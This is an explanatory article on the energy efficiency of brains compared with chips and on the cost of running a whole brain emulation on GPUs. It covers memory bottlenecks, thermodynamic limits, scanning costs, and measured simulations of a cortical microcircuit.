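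The survey's figures also cover only what a chip does after data has reached its arithmetic circuits. The largest memory among the 170 systems holds 288 gigabytes. Olin-Ammentorp estimates from the variety of synapse sizes that a synapse stores about 4.7 bits, which gives the brain 59 to 590 terabytes, 200 to 2,000 times as much. The brain computes where this data is stored, so it doesn't have to move the data to separate circuits first.

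### The brain's economies on a flat, fast chip

A synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it, so the brain never has to fetch that value from a separate memory. Ordinary chips store numbers apart from the circuits that do arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much.

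Neurons are also silent most of the time. If ten spikes in a fifth of a second count as a strong signal, Lennie calculates that the human cortex has enough energy for 1 neuron in 312 to send one at any moment. A clocked chip that updates every synapse each millisecond saves nothing when neurons are silent. At one spike a second, 999 of every 1,000 updates process no spike. Event-driven software can skip the empty updates, but spikes occur in scattered places, and graphics chips work best when thousands of circuits do the same thing to neighbouring data.

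The brain's wiring is harder to imitate. According to *Making BREAD*, the brain saves energy by packing its connections into three dimensions, with many short links and few long ones. Markovic and colleagues put the average at 10,000 synapses per neuron, more than current electronics can connect, because chip circuits lie mostly in a plane and each output can drive only a limited number of inputs. Chip designers instead send spikes as addressed messages over shared lines, which use a lot of energy. Cannell (2022), in the LessWrong post *Brain Efficiency*, estimates that moving one bit one millimetre along an ordinary on-chip wire takes about 100 femtojoules. That is as much energy as six synaptic events use by the ion count. Stacking circuits into a block would shorten the wires, but the block would be difficult to cool, because a chip has to lose heat through its surface, whereas blood carries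 heat away from all parts of the brain.

A neuron uses almost no extra energy to add its inputs, because currents from thousands of synapses merge on its membrane and the resulting voltage is the sum. A digital adder has to switch many transistors for each sum. The neuron's signals are also small, around 70 millivolts, while a chip typically uses about 1 volt. The energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so the same wire would take about 200 times less energy at the neuron's voltage. But lowering a chip's voltage makes its transistors switch more slowly.

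Small signals are easily lost in noise, and the brain tolerates these losses to a degree that no chip designer would accept. A synapse can ignore half its spikes, but a computer part that missed half its inputs would count as broken. Markovic and colleagues argue that this tolerance is part of what lets cells work on so little energy. In a digital chip, one wrong bit in an address or an instruction can crash the program, so designers build a safety margin into every switch. Cannell estimates that a graphics chip of 2021 uses a few hundred electrons' worth of energy each time a transistor switches, compared with one in a minimal design. Arithmetic with 4-bit numbers saves some of that energy by making the numbers coarser, but each remaining bit still has to be right.

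The brain is also slow. A neuron fires at most about a thousand times a second, and an axon carries signals at up to 100 metres a second. Cannell puts both at about a millionth of the speed of current computers. This slowness limits the brain's heat to what blood can remove, and the brain loses little by it because every synapse is a separate device working in parallel with the others. An operator who slowed a chip a million times would use far less power, but electricity is only about 7% of the cost of Epoch AI's model data centre, so the operator would still pay most of the cost for a millionth of the work. It makes more sense to run each circuit fast and have it do the work of many neurons in turn.

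### One fast circuit for half a million neurons

A circuit that does one multiplication per cycle at a billion cycles a second can do the arithmetic for a billion synapses, if each synapse receives one spike a second. About 500,000 average neurons have that many synapses, and about 170,000 such circuits could do the synaptic arithmetic for the whole brain. That isn't much silicon by current standards. Cannell thinks one graphics chip from 2021 could do arithmetic fast enough for a brain-sized network running at brain speed. At 20 femtojoules per operation, all of the brain's synaptic arithmetic would take 3.4 watts.

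But the circuit has to look up the strength of each of its billion synapses, and at 4.7 bits apiece, the strengths fill about 590 megabytes. Computers usually keep recently used numbers in a small, fast memory called a cache, because programs often reuse them soon. Here, the program uses each strength only once a second on average, and the circuit processes a billion others in between. An H100's main cache holds 50 megabytes, and thousands of circuits share it, so nearly every event requires reading from the main memory.

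At 1.3 nanojoules a trip, 170 trillion trips a second would take about 220 kilowatts. A programmer could reduce this to about 28 kilowatts by shrinking each synaptic strength to 8 bits and storing one neuron's synapses side by side, so that each trip brings in several of them. That is still some 8,000 times the power the arithmetic uses. Cannell gets a similar result for a machine that updates everything at each tick. Moving 10^15 bits of synaptic strengths 3 centimetres from memory chips to processor takes about 3 kilojoules, so doing it a hundred times a second takes 300 kilowatts. The brain leaves the strengths where they are and sends only each neuron's output over such distances, so it moves about 10,000 times less data.

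Memory capacity is a separate problem. Storing 170 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits each takes 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s. The LessWrong essay's figure of 3 to 5 petabytes, which allows 18 to 29 bytes per synapse for plasticity and other state, would require 30 to 50 times as many H100s. An operator would be renting these chips mainly for their memory, and most of their arithmetic circuits would be idle.

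The operator could try to use the spare arithmetic by running many copies of one person, fetching each synapse's strength once and applying it in all of them. Hanson's spurs, short-lived copies that start from one saved state, would begin with identical synapses, but their neurons would soon fire at different moments. At one spike a second and a time step of a millisecond, a given neuron fires in about one copy per thousand at each step, so the operator would need well over a thousand spurs before one fetch regularly served two of them. As the spurs learned, their synapses would also change in different ways, and the operator would have to store and fetch those differences too.

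Another option is to put the strengths in fast memory right beside the arithmetic, as the brain does. The usual kind, SRAM, takes six transistors per bit, and Olin-Ammentorp notes that its cells have hardly shrunk in recent generations of chips. A hundred terabytes of it would need about 5 × 10^15 transistors, as many as 60,000 H100s contain. This would save most of the energy used for fetching the strengths, but it would take 48 times as many H100s' worth of silicon as storing them in the H100s' ordinary memory, and silicon is the expensive part of the system.

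### How close the brain is to the limits of physics

If the brain already used about as little energy as physics allows, any efficient machine for running a mind would probably have to resemble it. The relevant limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing information always produces heat. A bit can be in two states before erasure and only one afterwards, and since the second law of thermodynamics forbids the total number of possible states to shrink, the surroundings have to take up the difference as heat:

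*Minimum heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2*

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, the minimum is 3 × 10^-21 joules. A synaptic event at 16 femtojoules uses about five million times as much.

Nobody knows how many bits the brain has to erase, so its distance from Landauer's limit is uncertain. Sandberg uses a study of a simple neuron model that loses about one bit per neuron with each spike. At that rate, the whole brain could in principle run on less than a billionth of a watt, and it uses about 10^11 times the minimum. Levy and Calvert, who define neural computation differently, find a gap of 10^8. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain's computing and communication at only 1.26 times Landauer's limit. It assumes 6 × 10^18 operations a second, each erasing 128 bits, which implies that neurons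 do arithmetic to sixteen decimal places. With 5 bits per operation, about what a synapse stores, the limit falls from 2.4 watts to less than 0.1, and the brain's computing and communication use more than thirty times that.

Landauer's limit matters most for emulations if they have to be very detailed. At body temperature, it allows a 20-watt computer about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. Sandberg's figure is more than twice that because it uses too low a value for the limit. With Sandberg's estimate of 800 trillion synapses, the lower figure comes to about 8 million erasures per synapse per second. The more detailed of the two neuron models, which tracks ion currents, needs 1.2 million floating-point operations per second for each compartment. If every synapse were a compartment, a conventional computer that erased more than seven bits per operation could not match the brain's 20 watts.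 The simpler model needs about a hundredth of the operations, so a computer running it could erase about a hundred times as many bits per operation.

Cannell argues that the brain is near the physical limits, based on Landauer's minimum and the further energy that working parts need. A switch needs about fifty times that minimum to work reliably. A wire behaves like a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and each tile uses energy to pass a bit to the next. A synapse does the equivalent of an 8-bit analog multiplication, which takes a large number of ions. Cannell's totals are roughly 0.1 to 1 watt for the brain's wiring and the same for its synapses. Cannell concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best possible for its size, and that efficient artificial minds would therefore come to resemble brains and even need something like an upbringing.

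*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, disputes each step. A reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but the machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. A computer can also multiply digitally, and the thermodynamic minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication is roughly a twenty-thousandth of Cannell's analog figure. Moving a bit has no minimum energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. Cannell answered that the post was about conventional computers, which dissipate the energy of each bit, and that hardly anyone is developing computers that recover it. When commenters pressed the point, Cannell agreed that the post should have made this clear more consistently.

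The claim about wires fared worse. Cannell and two others funded prizes for good technical arguments on the question, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the results. One winner, Steven Byrnes, pointed out that the voltage along a short wire on a chip rises everywhere at practically the same time, so the wire does not act as a row of tiles copying a bit from one to the next. Another calculated that an ordinary 100-metre coaxial cable could carry data using about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than the lowest figure Cannell's model allowed. Chip wires use 10 to 100 femtojoules because of engineering constraints. The contest's organiser, a self-described layman who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it and thought the tile model was probably invalid.

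The objections don't refute Cannell's point about memory. A machine with a fixed power budget can read a small memory very often or a huge one slowly, and the brain does the latter. This trade-off holds for the wires engineers can build today, even if physics permits better ones, and it is why the fetching problem is so severe.

### A design for cells or a design for minds

Even if the brain were the best possible machine for its materials, it might be a poor template for silicon. Evolution had to build it from living cells, which grow from the inside, run on sugar and carry signals through salt water. Silicon has different constraints, so the best design for it may also be different.

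Sparse firing in the brain is partly a response to the energy needed to pump sodium. Lennie draws on an analysis by Levy and Baxter in which the best fraction of active neurons depends on how much energy a spike takes compared with silence. In human cortex, firing ten spikes in a fifth of a second takes more than a hundred times as much energy as resting, and the best fraction is about 3%. If spikes took less energy, the best code would use more of them, so a designer whose hardware has different energy needs has no reason to copy the exact rate. There is also no reason to copy the brain's slowness, much of which is imposed by ions, because a chip that did so would waste transistors' million-fold advantage in speed.

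Keeping memory next to computation, by contrast, saves energy in silicon as well as in cells, because both use more energy to move signals farther. By the figures above, the extra energy on a chip is enormous. Staying idle until something happens also saves energy in any material, if detecting events takes little enough energy. The transfer argument therefore seems right about those two features but weak as an argument for copying the whole brain. Even Markovic and colleagues, who favour brain-like hardware, don't expect ordinary transistors to be enough for it. They think it requires new materials, including nanoscale devices that store a value and apply it in the same place.

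Sandberg wrote the 2016 paper in response to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had argued that energy requirements would delay thinking machines for a long time. Krauss estimated that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, compared with 10 watts for the brain. Closing a gap of 10^12 would take 40 doublings in efficiency, or 120 years if each doubling took three years.

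Sandberg first objects to the size of the gap. At the average efficiency of the world's computers, 10 terawatts corresponds to 4 × 10^20 operations a second, and with better chips to about 10^22. Most estimates of the brain's capacity are lower, and one collection of them had a median of 10^18. A good graphics card of the time used 0.04 nanojoules per operation, so 10^18 operations a second would have taken 40 megawatts, a 250,000th of Krauss's figure. Efficiency had also been doubling every 1.6 years, not every three. An H100 now does about 10^15 operations a second on up to 700 watts, so 10^18 would take about 700 kilowatts. That is still 35,000 times what the brain uses, and it counts only the operations.

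The other objection is that a machine doesn't have to think the way a brain does. Sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds, because the person works through layers of perception and attention that evolved for other purposes. Sandberg expects AI designed from scratch to find many such shortcuts, so the brain's 20 watts is enough to run a mind but may be more than a mind needs.

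An emulation can't take those shortcuts, because its purpose is to reproduce how the brain works. Sandberg therefore sees a use for emulation only if nobody finds another route to AI, or if someone wants to copy a particular brain for its properties or its individuality. An emulation of an engineer adding up the loads on a beam by hand would simulate about 10^16 synaptic events a minute, though the same chips could compute the sum directly in well under a microsecond.

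## A brain emulation on rented GPUs: the price per hour

The figure of $40,000 an hour comes from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Its author posts on LessWrong as djbinder, according to PulseAugur, an AI news aggregator. Djbinder took the size of the problem from Zanichelli and colleagues, and an appendix to the essay estimates how many graphics chips (GPUs) one emulation needs. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendix. The calculation is rough and contains at least one error, but it gives the inputs for each step, so readers can see what drives the price.

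### Updating every synapse at every tick

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate how much computing two models of the human brain need. In the simpler one, each neuron is a single point. The more detailed one, which djbinder uses, splits each neuron into five compartments with their own voltages and ion channels, which is probably enough detail to capture the computation in a neuron's branches. Its synapses follow the Tsodyks-Markram model, in which each synapse has a stock of transmitter that runs down with use and then recovers.

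The computer moves this model forward in ticks of 0.1 milliseconds. At each tick, a neuron takes about 345 floating-point operations and a synapse takes 8. One second of brain time has 10,000 ticks, so the arithmetic comes to

*Neurons: 86 billion × 345 × 10,000 = 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s*

*Synapses: 170 trillion × 8 × 10,000 = 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s*

A neuron needs over 40 times as much arithmetic as a synapse, but each neuron has about 2,000 synapses, so synapses account for 98% of the total.

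An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP/s, but only with special circuits that multiply large, dense blocks of numbers. A brain's connections are sparse and irregular, so djbinder assumes the emulation has to use the chip's ordinary circuits, which do 67 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, the arithmetic takes 209,000 H100s. Zanichelli and colleagues use the faster circuits in their comparison with Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s. Colossus has about seven times the speed this model needs if the emulation can use the faster circuits, but less than half if it has to use the ordinary ones.

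Reading the synapses from memory is harder still. Each synapse takes up 16 bytes, and the chips have to read all 170 trillion of them 10,000 times a second, or 27 million terabytes a second. An H100 reads about 3 terabytes a second, so the emulation would need nine million of them. djbinder, citing a forecast, thinks the world had twice that much AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If the chips could avoid nine reads in ten by reusing data they already held, the emulation would still need 900,000 H100s and cost $1.8 million an hour.

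### Computing only when a spike arrives

Nearly all this work is unnecessary, because a synapse that receives no spike simply goes on recovering from its last one, along a known curve:

*Transmitter available now = 1 − (1 − amount left after the last spike) × e^(−t/τ)*

Here t is the time since the last spike, τ is the synapse's recovery time, and a full stock counts as 1. If a spike leaves half the stock and τ is half a second, the synapse is back to 93% of its full stock one second later. An event-driven program calculates the stock only when the next spike arrives.

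The appendix allows about 100 operations for each arriving spike, to cover three calculations of this kind and some bookkeeping. At one spike a second, a synapse therefore needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, an 800-fold reduction. The emulation's total falls only about 44-fold, because the voltage in a detailed neuron changes continuously and the computer still has to update it at every tick. The neurons still need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and the synapses add 1.7 × 10^16.

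Some of this saving disappears in practice because GPUs handle scattered updates inefficiently and the emulation has to send spikes between GPUs. The appendix gives a realistic saving of 10 to 50 times. The main uncertainty is traffic between GPUs, because published benchmarks cover only networks that fit on one GPU. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the advantage can shrink in large, densely connected networks with high firing rates, where keeping track of events becomes a burden. They also note that most brain-simulation software for GPUs still lacks event-driven features.

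The appendix estimates that the arithmetic needs about 5,000 H100s, assuming a 25-fold saving and 16-bit numbers, which double the chips' speed. This estimate counts the benefit of 16-bit numbers twice. Counting it once gives about 9,000, including the extra arithmetic for learning. The error doesn't affect the hourly price, because the emulation needs more than 9,000 chips just to store its synapses.

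### Why memory sets the number of chips

Event-driven updating doesn't reduce storage, since an inactive synapse takes up as much memory as an active one. For the emulation to learn, each synapse must also store a record of its recent activity, which raises its size from 16 to about 32 bytes and the total to more than 5 petabytes. Using 16-bit numbers reduces the total only to about 3.5 petabytes, because each synapse also stores the address of the neuron it connects to, and that address can't be rounded.

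The remaining option is to leave out some synapses. Many biological synapses are weak and a few are very strong, so djbinder suggests that dropping the weakest 50% to 90% might do little harm. The essay's three cases differ mainly in how much pruning they assume.

| Case | Pruning | Memory | H100s | Price per hour at $2 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | None | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
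| Central | Moderate | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Optimistic | Aggressive | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

The chip counts are rounded down. At 80 gigabytes per H100, 2 petabytes fill 25,000 chips, which cost $50,000 an hour. The essay's main text also puts an emulation's state at 3 to 5 petabytes, but 20,000 H100s hold only 1.6 petabytes.

The central price therefore depends on pruning, which nobody has validated in a detailed brain simulation. Pruning is also riskiest in a faithful copy of one engineer, because weak connections may hold some of what distinguishes the engineer from other people. Without pruning, the price is at least $80,000 an hour. If the variables for learning need 32-bit precision, the memory grows to about 4.5 petabytes and the price to more than $110,000 an hour.

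### The price of ten minutes' thought

At $40,000 an hour, an emulation running at the speed of a biological brain costs about $6,700 for the ten-minute answer, compared with $33 for the engineer. The chips have spare arithmetic capacity, so the emulation can run faster, which lowers the cost of each answer.

The speed is limited because every GPU has to finish a tick before any of them can start the next. With 20,000 GPUs, each one handles 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times life speed, a tick lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for the synapses and for messages between chips. At ten times life speed, a tick lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short to update the neurons. At a hundred times, it lasts one microsecond, about the time a message takes to cross the network and return. The essay's estimate of the limit is therefore about five times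 life speed, at which the answer takes two minutes and costs $1,300.

This limit looks optimistic. If running the emulation at the speed of a biological brain takes the arithmetic of 9,000 H100s, then 20,000 H100s can run it only about 2.2 times as fast, and the answer costs $3,000.

Memory traffic also limits the emulation's speed. At one spike per synapse per second, an H100 full of synapses has to read and write back all 80 gigabytes in each second of brain time, or 160 gigabytes a second at life speed. Scattered reads and writes should achieve 10% to 30% of the chip's 3 terabytes a second, according to the appendix, which would allow 1.9 to 5.6 times life speed. If the average synapse received three spikes a second, the range would fall to 0.6 to 1.9, and the emulation might run slower than the human.

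The emulation would be expensive to run even on owned hardware. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has about 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, roughly what the emulation needs if it can learn, uses 32-bit numbers and isn't pruned. Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical cost for such a machine. Spread over five years of continuous use, that is about $13,700 an hour, or $2,300 for the ten-minute answer in real time, before electricity and staff.

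### If the brain needs less computing

Human-level thinking may not require simulating neurons with five compartments each. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. One method adds up the computing needed to reproduce learning and the signalling between neurons, and gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. In a summary for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does.

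Carlsmith's estimate is about a 14,000th of the operations needed to update everything at every tick. Spread over 170 trillion synaptic events a second, it comes to six operations per event, with none left for the neurons. But the estimate is for performing tasks as well as a brain, which a program could do without reproducing any particular brain.

A brain emulation needs far more GPUs for memory than for arithmetic. On ordinary circuits, 10^15 FLOP/s takes about 15 H100s, which together rent for $30 an hour. If arithmetic were the only cost, the ten-minute answer would cost $5, less than the human engineer's. Holding 170 trillion synapses in memory takes about 2,100 H100s at one byte per synapse, which is enough to store the synapse's strength but not the address of the neuron it connects to. Running at the speed of a biological brain, the emulation then costs about $4,250 an hour, and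 the answer about $710.

These 2,100 chips have over 100 times the arithmetic capacity the emulation needs, so it could run faster, up to the limit set by memory traffic. If each event reads one byte and the chips achieve 10% to 30% of their peak reading rate, that limit is roughly 4 to 11 times biological speed. An hour of thought would then cost about $380 to $1,100, or two to six times the engineer's fee. This is a very favourable case because it leaves out learning, addresses and network delay.

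Other estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of thousands, partly because they count different things. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) counts synaptic events as operations and uses 10^16 FLOP/s and a petabyte of memory, but only as a reference unit. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* gets 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s by assuming that a neuron does 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike and fires at its physical maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, whereas real neurons average about one spike a second. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that emulating a human brain with the simplest neuron models would take 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes.

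| Estimate | Arithmetic, FLOP/s | H100s for arithmetic | Memory | H100s for memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, with one byte per synapse | 10^15 | 15 | 170 terabytes | 2,100 |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10^16 | 150 | 1 petabyte | 12,500 |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 | 1,300 to 26,000 | 7,500 petabytes | 94 million |
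| Schons | 10^19 | 150,000 | 1 to 3 petabytes | 12,500 to 37,500 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, detailed model, every tick | 1.4 × 10^19 | 209,000 | 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 |

Memory requires more chips than arithmetic in the first three rows, and would in the last row too with event-driven updating. Schons also arrives at 20,000 GPUs, but this only weakly supports djbinder's figure, because Schons co-wrote the report djbinder relies on and the two totals describe different brains. Djbinder's neurons are far more detailed, and the emulation fits on 20,000 chips only after pruning.

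The range could be wider still. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation gave estimates from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues don't regard their detailed model as an upper limit. Full realism might take hundreds of compartments per neuron, and both of their models omit hormone-like signals and non-neuronal cells.

Michael Andregg, who founded a company that builds optical computers, was more hopeful in a talk on running a human brain emulation. According to the Foresight Institute's summary, he thinks the computing may be less of a challenge than people assume if simulating the brain's circuits is enough, but that most estimates overlook communication. The talk put the price of networking equipment at $10 for each gigabit per second. If every spike travels to each of its synapses as a separate 32-bit message, the network carries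 5.4 million gigabits a second and costs $54 million, or about $1,200 an hour over five years. That is only 3% of the emulation's rent, so network capacity looks affordable. Delay is harder to reduce by spending more, because all the chips have to wait for the slowest message at every time step.

### Newer chips and cheaper memory

The H100 dates from 2022, and newer accelerators have more memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, so about 7,000 of them can store the central case's 2 petabytes. Running the emulation on them is cheaper if each rents for less than $7.20 an hour, which is 3.6 times the price of an H100.

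The gain per person-hour is smaller because fewer chips share the arithmetic. Each of the 7,000 chips must update 12 million neurons every tick. If a chip's ordinary circuits are no faster than an H100's, these updates take 33 microseconds, which limits the emulation to three times life speed, not counting the time needed for synapses.

The operator could also use ordinary server memory, which costs less per gigabyte but is slower to read. Suppose each server has 2 terabytes of memory and can move 0.5 terabytes a second. A thousand servers could hold the emulation, but at one spike per synapse per second, each must move 4 terabytes per second of brain time. If scattered reads and writes run at 10% to 30% of the peak rate, the emulation runs 27 to 80 times slower than real time. To match the GPUs' $40,000 per person-hour, each server would have to rent for $0.50 to $1.50 an hour. The ten-minute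 answer would take between four and a half and thirteen hours.

### How far the price has to fall

The engineer's $200 an hour pays for 100 H100s at $2 an hour each. Together they have 8 terabytes of memory, which is less than half a bit for each synapse in a human brain. If the emulation runs at five times life speed, it does five hours of work per hour, so the same rate pays for 500 H100s, or not quite two bits per synapse. Recording a synapse's connections, strength, type and position takes about 100 bits, according to the LessWrong essay.

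The price per person-hour has to fall 40-fold to match the engineer's if the emulation runs at five times the speed of a biological brain, and 200-fold if it runs at the same speed. How long this takes depends on which part of the hardware has to improve. Zanichelli and colleagues give growth rates for three of the parts in the table below. Their rate for memory capacity comes from comparing El Capitan with Japan's 2004 Earth Simulator, which had 1/540 as much memory.

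| What has to improve | Growth every two years | Years to improve 40-fold | Years to improve 200-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3.0 times | 7 | 10 |
| Memory capacity | 1.9 times | 12 | 17 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 16 | 23 |
| Connections between chips | 1.4 times | 22 | 31 |

These are rates of technical progress, so prices would fall as fast only if each new generation of machines cost no more than the last. The emulation depends mostly on memory capacity and then on bandwidth, which suggests a wait of 12 to 23 years. Most of the progress in AI chips comes from fast growth in arithmetic speed, which does little to shorten that wait.

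Renters paid $2.74 an hour for an H100 in October 2026, 37% more than djbinder assumes. At that price, an hour of emulation costs about $55,000, and the gap widens to between 55 and 270 times. Closing it would take about a year longer at the growth rate for memory capacity. The 2026 shortage of memory chips could add to the delay, since an emulation needs memory more than anything else.

Better software might help sooner. Pruning that cut memory use tenfold would match about seven years of progress in memory capacity, if it preserved the person. Training a smaller network to imitate the emulation might save more, but the result would be a different kind of product, closer to a language model.

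### Paying for the scan

The running cost excludes the scan, whose price is even less certain. In the 1980s, the first complete wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system cost about $16,500 per neuron, according to Schons. Recent projects on small animals such as fruit flies cost about $100 per neuron. At that rate, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Scanning one for $1 billion would require a price of about one cent per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the price will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030, or $86 billion for a human brain. Schons's own estimate is about $100 billion for the first human brain and tens of billions for each later one, because later scans can reuse the microscopes.

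The LessWrong essay's much lower figure of $4 billion covers little more than microscopes. It assumes 16,000 microscopes running for a year, at up to $250,000 each, with faster optics than anyone has yet combined with this kind of tissue preparation. Software then has to trace every neuron through the images, and people have to correct its mistakes. In one sample of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours.

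PATHFINDER, a recent AI tool, cuts proofreading work about 80-fold. At the $10 an hour that outsourced proofreaders earn, the remaining hours would cost $38 billion, so the $4 billion figure is realistic only if proofreading becomes almost fully automatic. Storing the raw images would add $2.4 billion a year at cloud prices, even after 100-fold compression.

The scan's cost per answer becomes affordable only if the emulation does an enormous amount of work. One copy running nonstop at human speed for ten years supplies 87,600 person-hours, so a $4 billion scan adds about $46,000 to the cost of each hour, more than the GPU rent. The scan's share falls below the engineer's $200 an hour after 20 million person-hours, which would take 228 copies running on 4.6 million H100s for ten years. Over the same period, a $100 billion scan would need 5,700 copies and 114 million H100s, nearly three times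 the world's expected stock at the end of 2026. Hanson's argument that copying makes the one-time cost negligible therefore depends on hardware becoming far cheaper first.

Scanning also destroys the brain, so the client in the $33 comparison would have to choose between the copy and a different engineer. The first emulations may not be copies of anyone. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, because no single brain will yield enough, and produce a generic human brain without any particular person's memories.

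### A cheaper brain that can't learn

Both of Zanichelli and colleagues' models leave out long-term plasticity, so neither could form new memories. Leaving it out of djbinder's emulation would roughly halve the computer memory required. With 16-bit numbers and no pruning, each synapse would take about 10 bytes, and the emulation would fit on 21,000 H100s instead of 44,000. The price of running it in real time would fall from about $88,000 an hour to $42,500.

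The cheaper emulation would keep the engineer's existing knowledge, as far as the scan had captured it. Its synapses would still weaken and recover over seconds, and ongoing network activity might let it keep a short question in mind. But it couldn't form lasting memories, so by the tenth minute it couldn't recall what it had worked out in the first. It might manage a question that an expert can answer at once, but would probably fail at one that requires reading drawings and comparing designs. The operator could restart it from the same saved state for each question, as with Hanson's spurs, but unlike a spur, it couldn't learn during its task.

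Plasticity may add more to the price than the extra memory it needs. In some models, learning depends on the calcium level inside each synapse. The appendix's proposal is to update that level 100 times a second, but its estimate includes only the arithmetic, not the memory traffic. Reading and rewriting a four-byte calcium value at all 170 trillion synapses at that rate would take 136 petabytes a second, the full bandwidth of 45,000 H100s at life speed. Programmers could avoid most of this traffic if they found a way to calculate calcium, too, only when a spike arrives.

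The learning rules are also uncertain. Djbinder points out that drugs, stress, lack of sleep and small genetic differences all change how people learn, and that current models of plasticity have no inputs for the chemistry behind these effects. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might start out as the engineer and drift, over days or weeks, towards someone with different habits and temperament. An operator could limit the drift by restarting the emulation often, but each restart would erase what it had learned about the client's building.

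## Measured simulations, from a square millimetre of cortex to a human-sized network

Nobody has run the emulation priced at $40,000 an hour in the LessWrong essay, but researchers have measured the speed and power draw of simpler brain-like networks. The best measurements come from a model of the circuit under one square millimetre of cortex, which teams have run on many kinds of hardware since 2018. A few much larger runs show what happens when a network spreads over thousands of chips.

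### The circuit under a square millimetre

Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published the model in 2014. It has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, arranged in four layers like those of real cortex. Each layer has one group of neurons that excites its targets and another that inhibits them. The model treats each neuron as a single point whose voltage drifts back towards rest between incoming spikes. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

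The model is demanding to simulate because of its wiring. Al Hafiz and Podobas (2026) report in *NeuroRing* that its neurons have 3,873 outgoing connections on average, and some have as many as 6,749. Earlier models had scaled such networks down, so it was unclear how much the scaling had changed their activity. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constructive community race*, a review of the results, that the 2014 model removed that doubt. Many of the reviewers, including Diesmann, built the systems they compare.

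A simulation counts only if its activity is accurate, since an inaccurate one needs less computing. The review recommends simulating 15 minutes of brain time and comparing three things with reference data: how often each neuron fires, how irregular the gaps between its spikes are, and how closely the spike counts of different neurons rise and fall together. Individual spikes don't have to match those in the reference data.

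Teams then report the real-time factor (below 1 is faster than life) and the energy per synaptic event:

*Energy per synaptic event = energy drawn at the wall socket ÷ number of synaptic events*

Ten seconds of brain time contain about 2.47 million spikes, or 3.2 per neuron per second, and these cause 9.6 billion synaptic events. A 1,000-watt machine running in real time would use 10,000 joules over those ten seconds, or about 1 microjoule (a millionth of a joule) per event. Neither measure includes the time and energy needed to build the network before the run, which can be substantial.

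### Results since 2018

The table shows eight of the review's fourteen results in nanojoules, or thousandths of a microjoule. FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays) are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

| Year | Hardware | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 servers with ordinary processors | 2.5 | 9,900 nJ |
| 2018 | 3 servers with ordinary processors | 4.6 | 5,800 nJ |
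| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 20 | 4,400 nJ |
| 2018 | One data-centre GPU | 1.8 | 470 nJ |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, with new software | 1.0 | 600 nJ |
| 2022 | One server with 128 processor cores | 0.67 | 330 nJ |
| 2023 | One consumer GPU | 0.27 | 74 nJ |
| 2023 | 35 FPGAs | 0.05 | 48 nJ |

Between the 2018 server runs and the 35 FPGAs, energy per event fell by a factor of 120 to 210, and the simulation became 50 to 90 times faster. Much of the energy saving came from switching from ordinary processors to other hardware. A single GPU already used only 470 nanojoules per event in 2018, based on the researchers' estimate of its power, and the best result in the table is only ten times lower. Software improvements also helped. In 2018, SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine made of many small low-power processors, took 20 seconds to simulate one second of brain time. A year later, the same type of chip ran the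 simulation in real time with a seventh of the energy.

By 2023, a gaming card used only about 50% more energy than the specialised FPGA system. The card was made on a much newer process (5 nanometres, against 28 for the FPGAs), and Senk and colleagues expect dedicated designs to win on equal terms. But buyers rarely get equal terms, because gaming cards sell in such numbers that their makers can afford each new process early, while machines for simulating brains have no comparable market.

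GPUs have a speed limit that dedicated hardware avoids. One of the leading GPU programs starts four routines on the chip for every 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time, and each takes at least 2.5 microseconds to start. Those start-up times alone limit the program to about ten times real time. The 35 FPGAs already run at twenty times real time, and a hundred times is plausible, according to the review.

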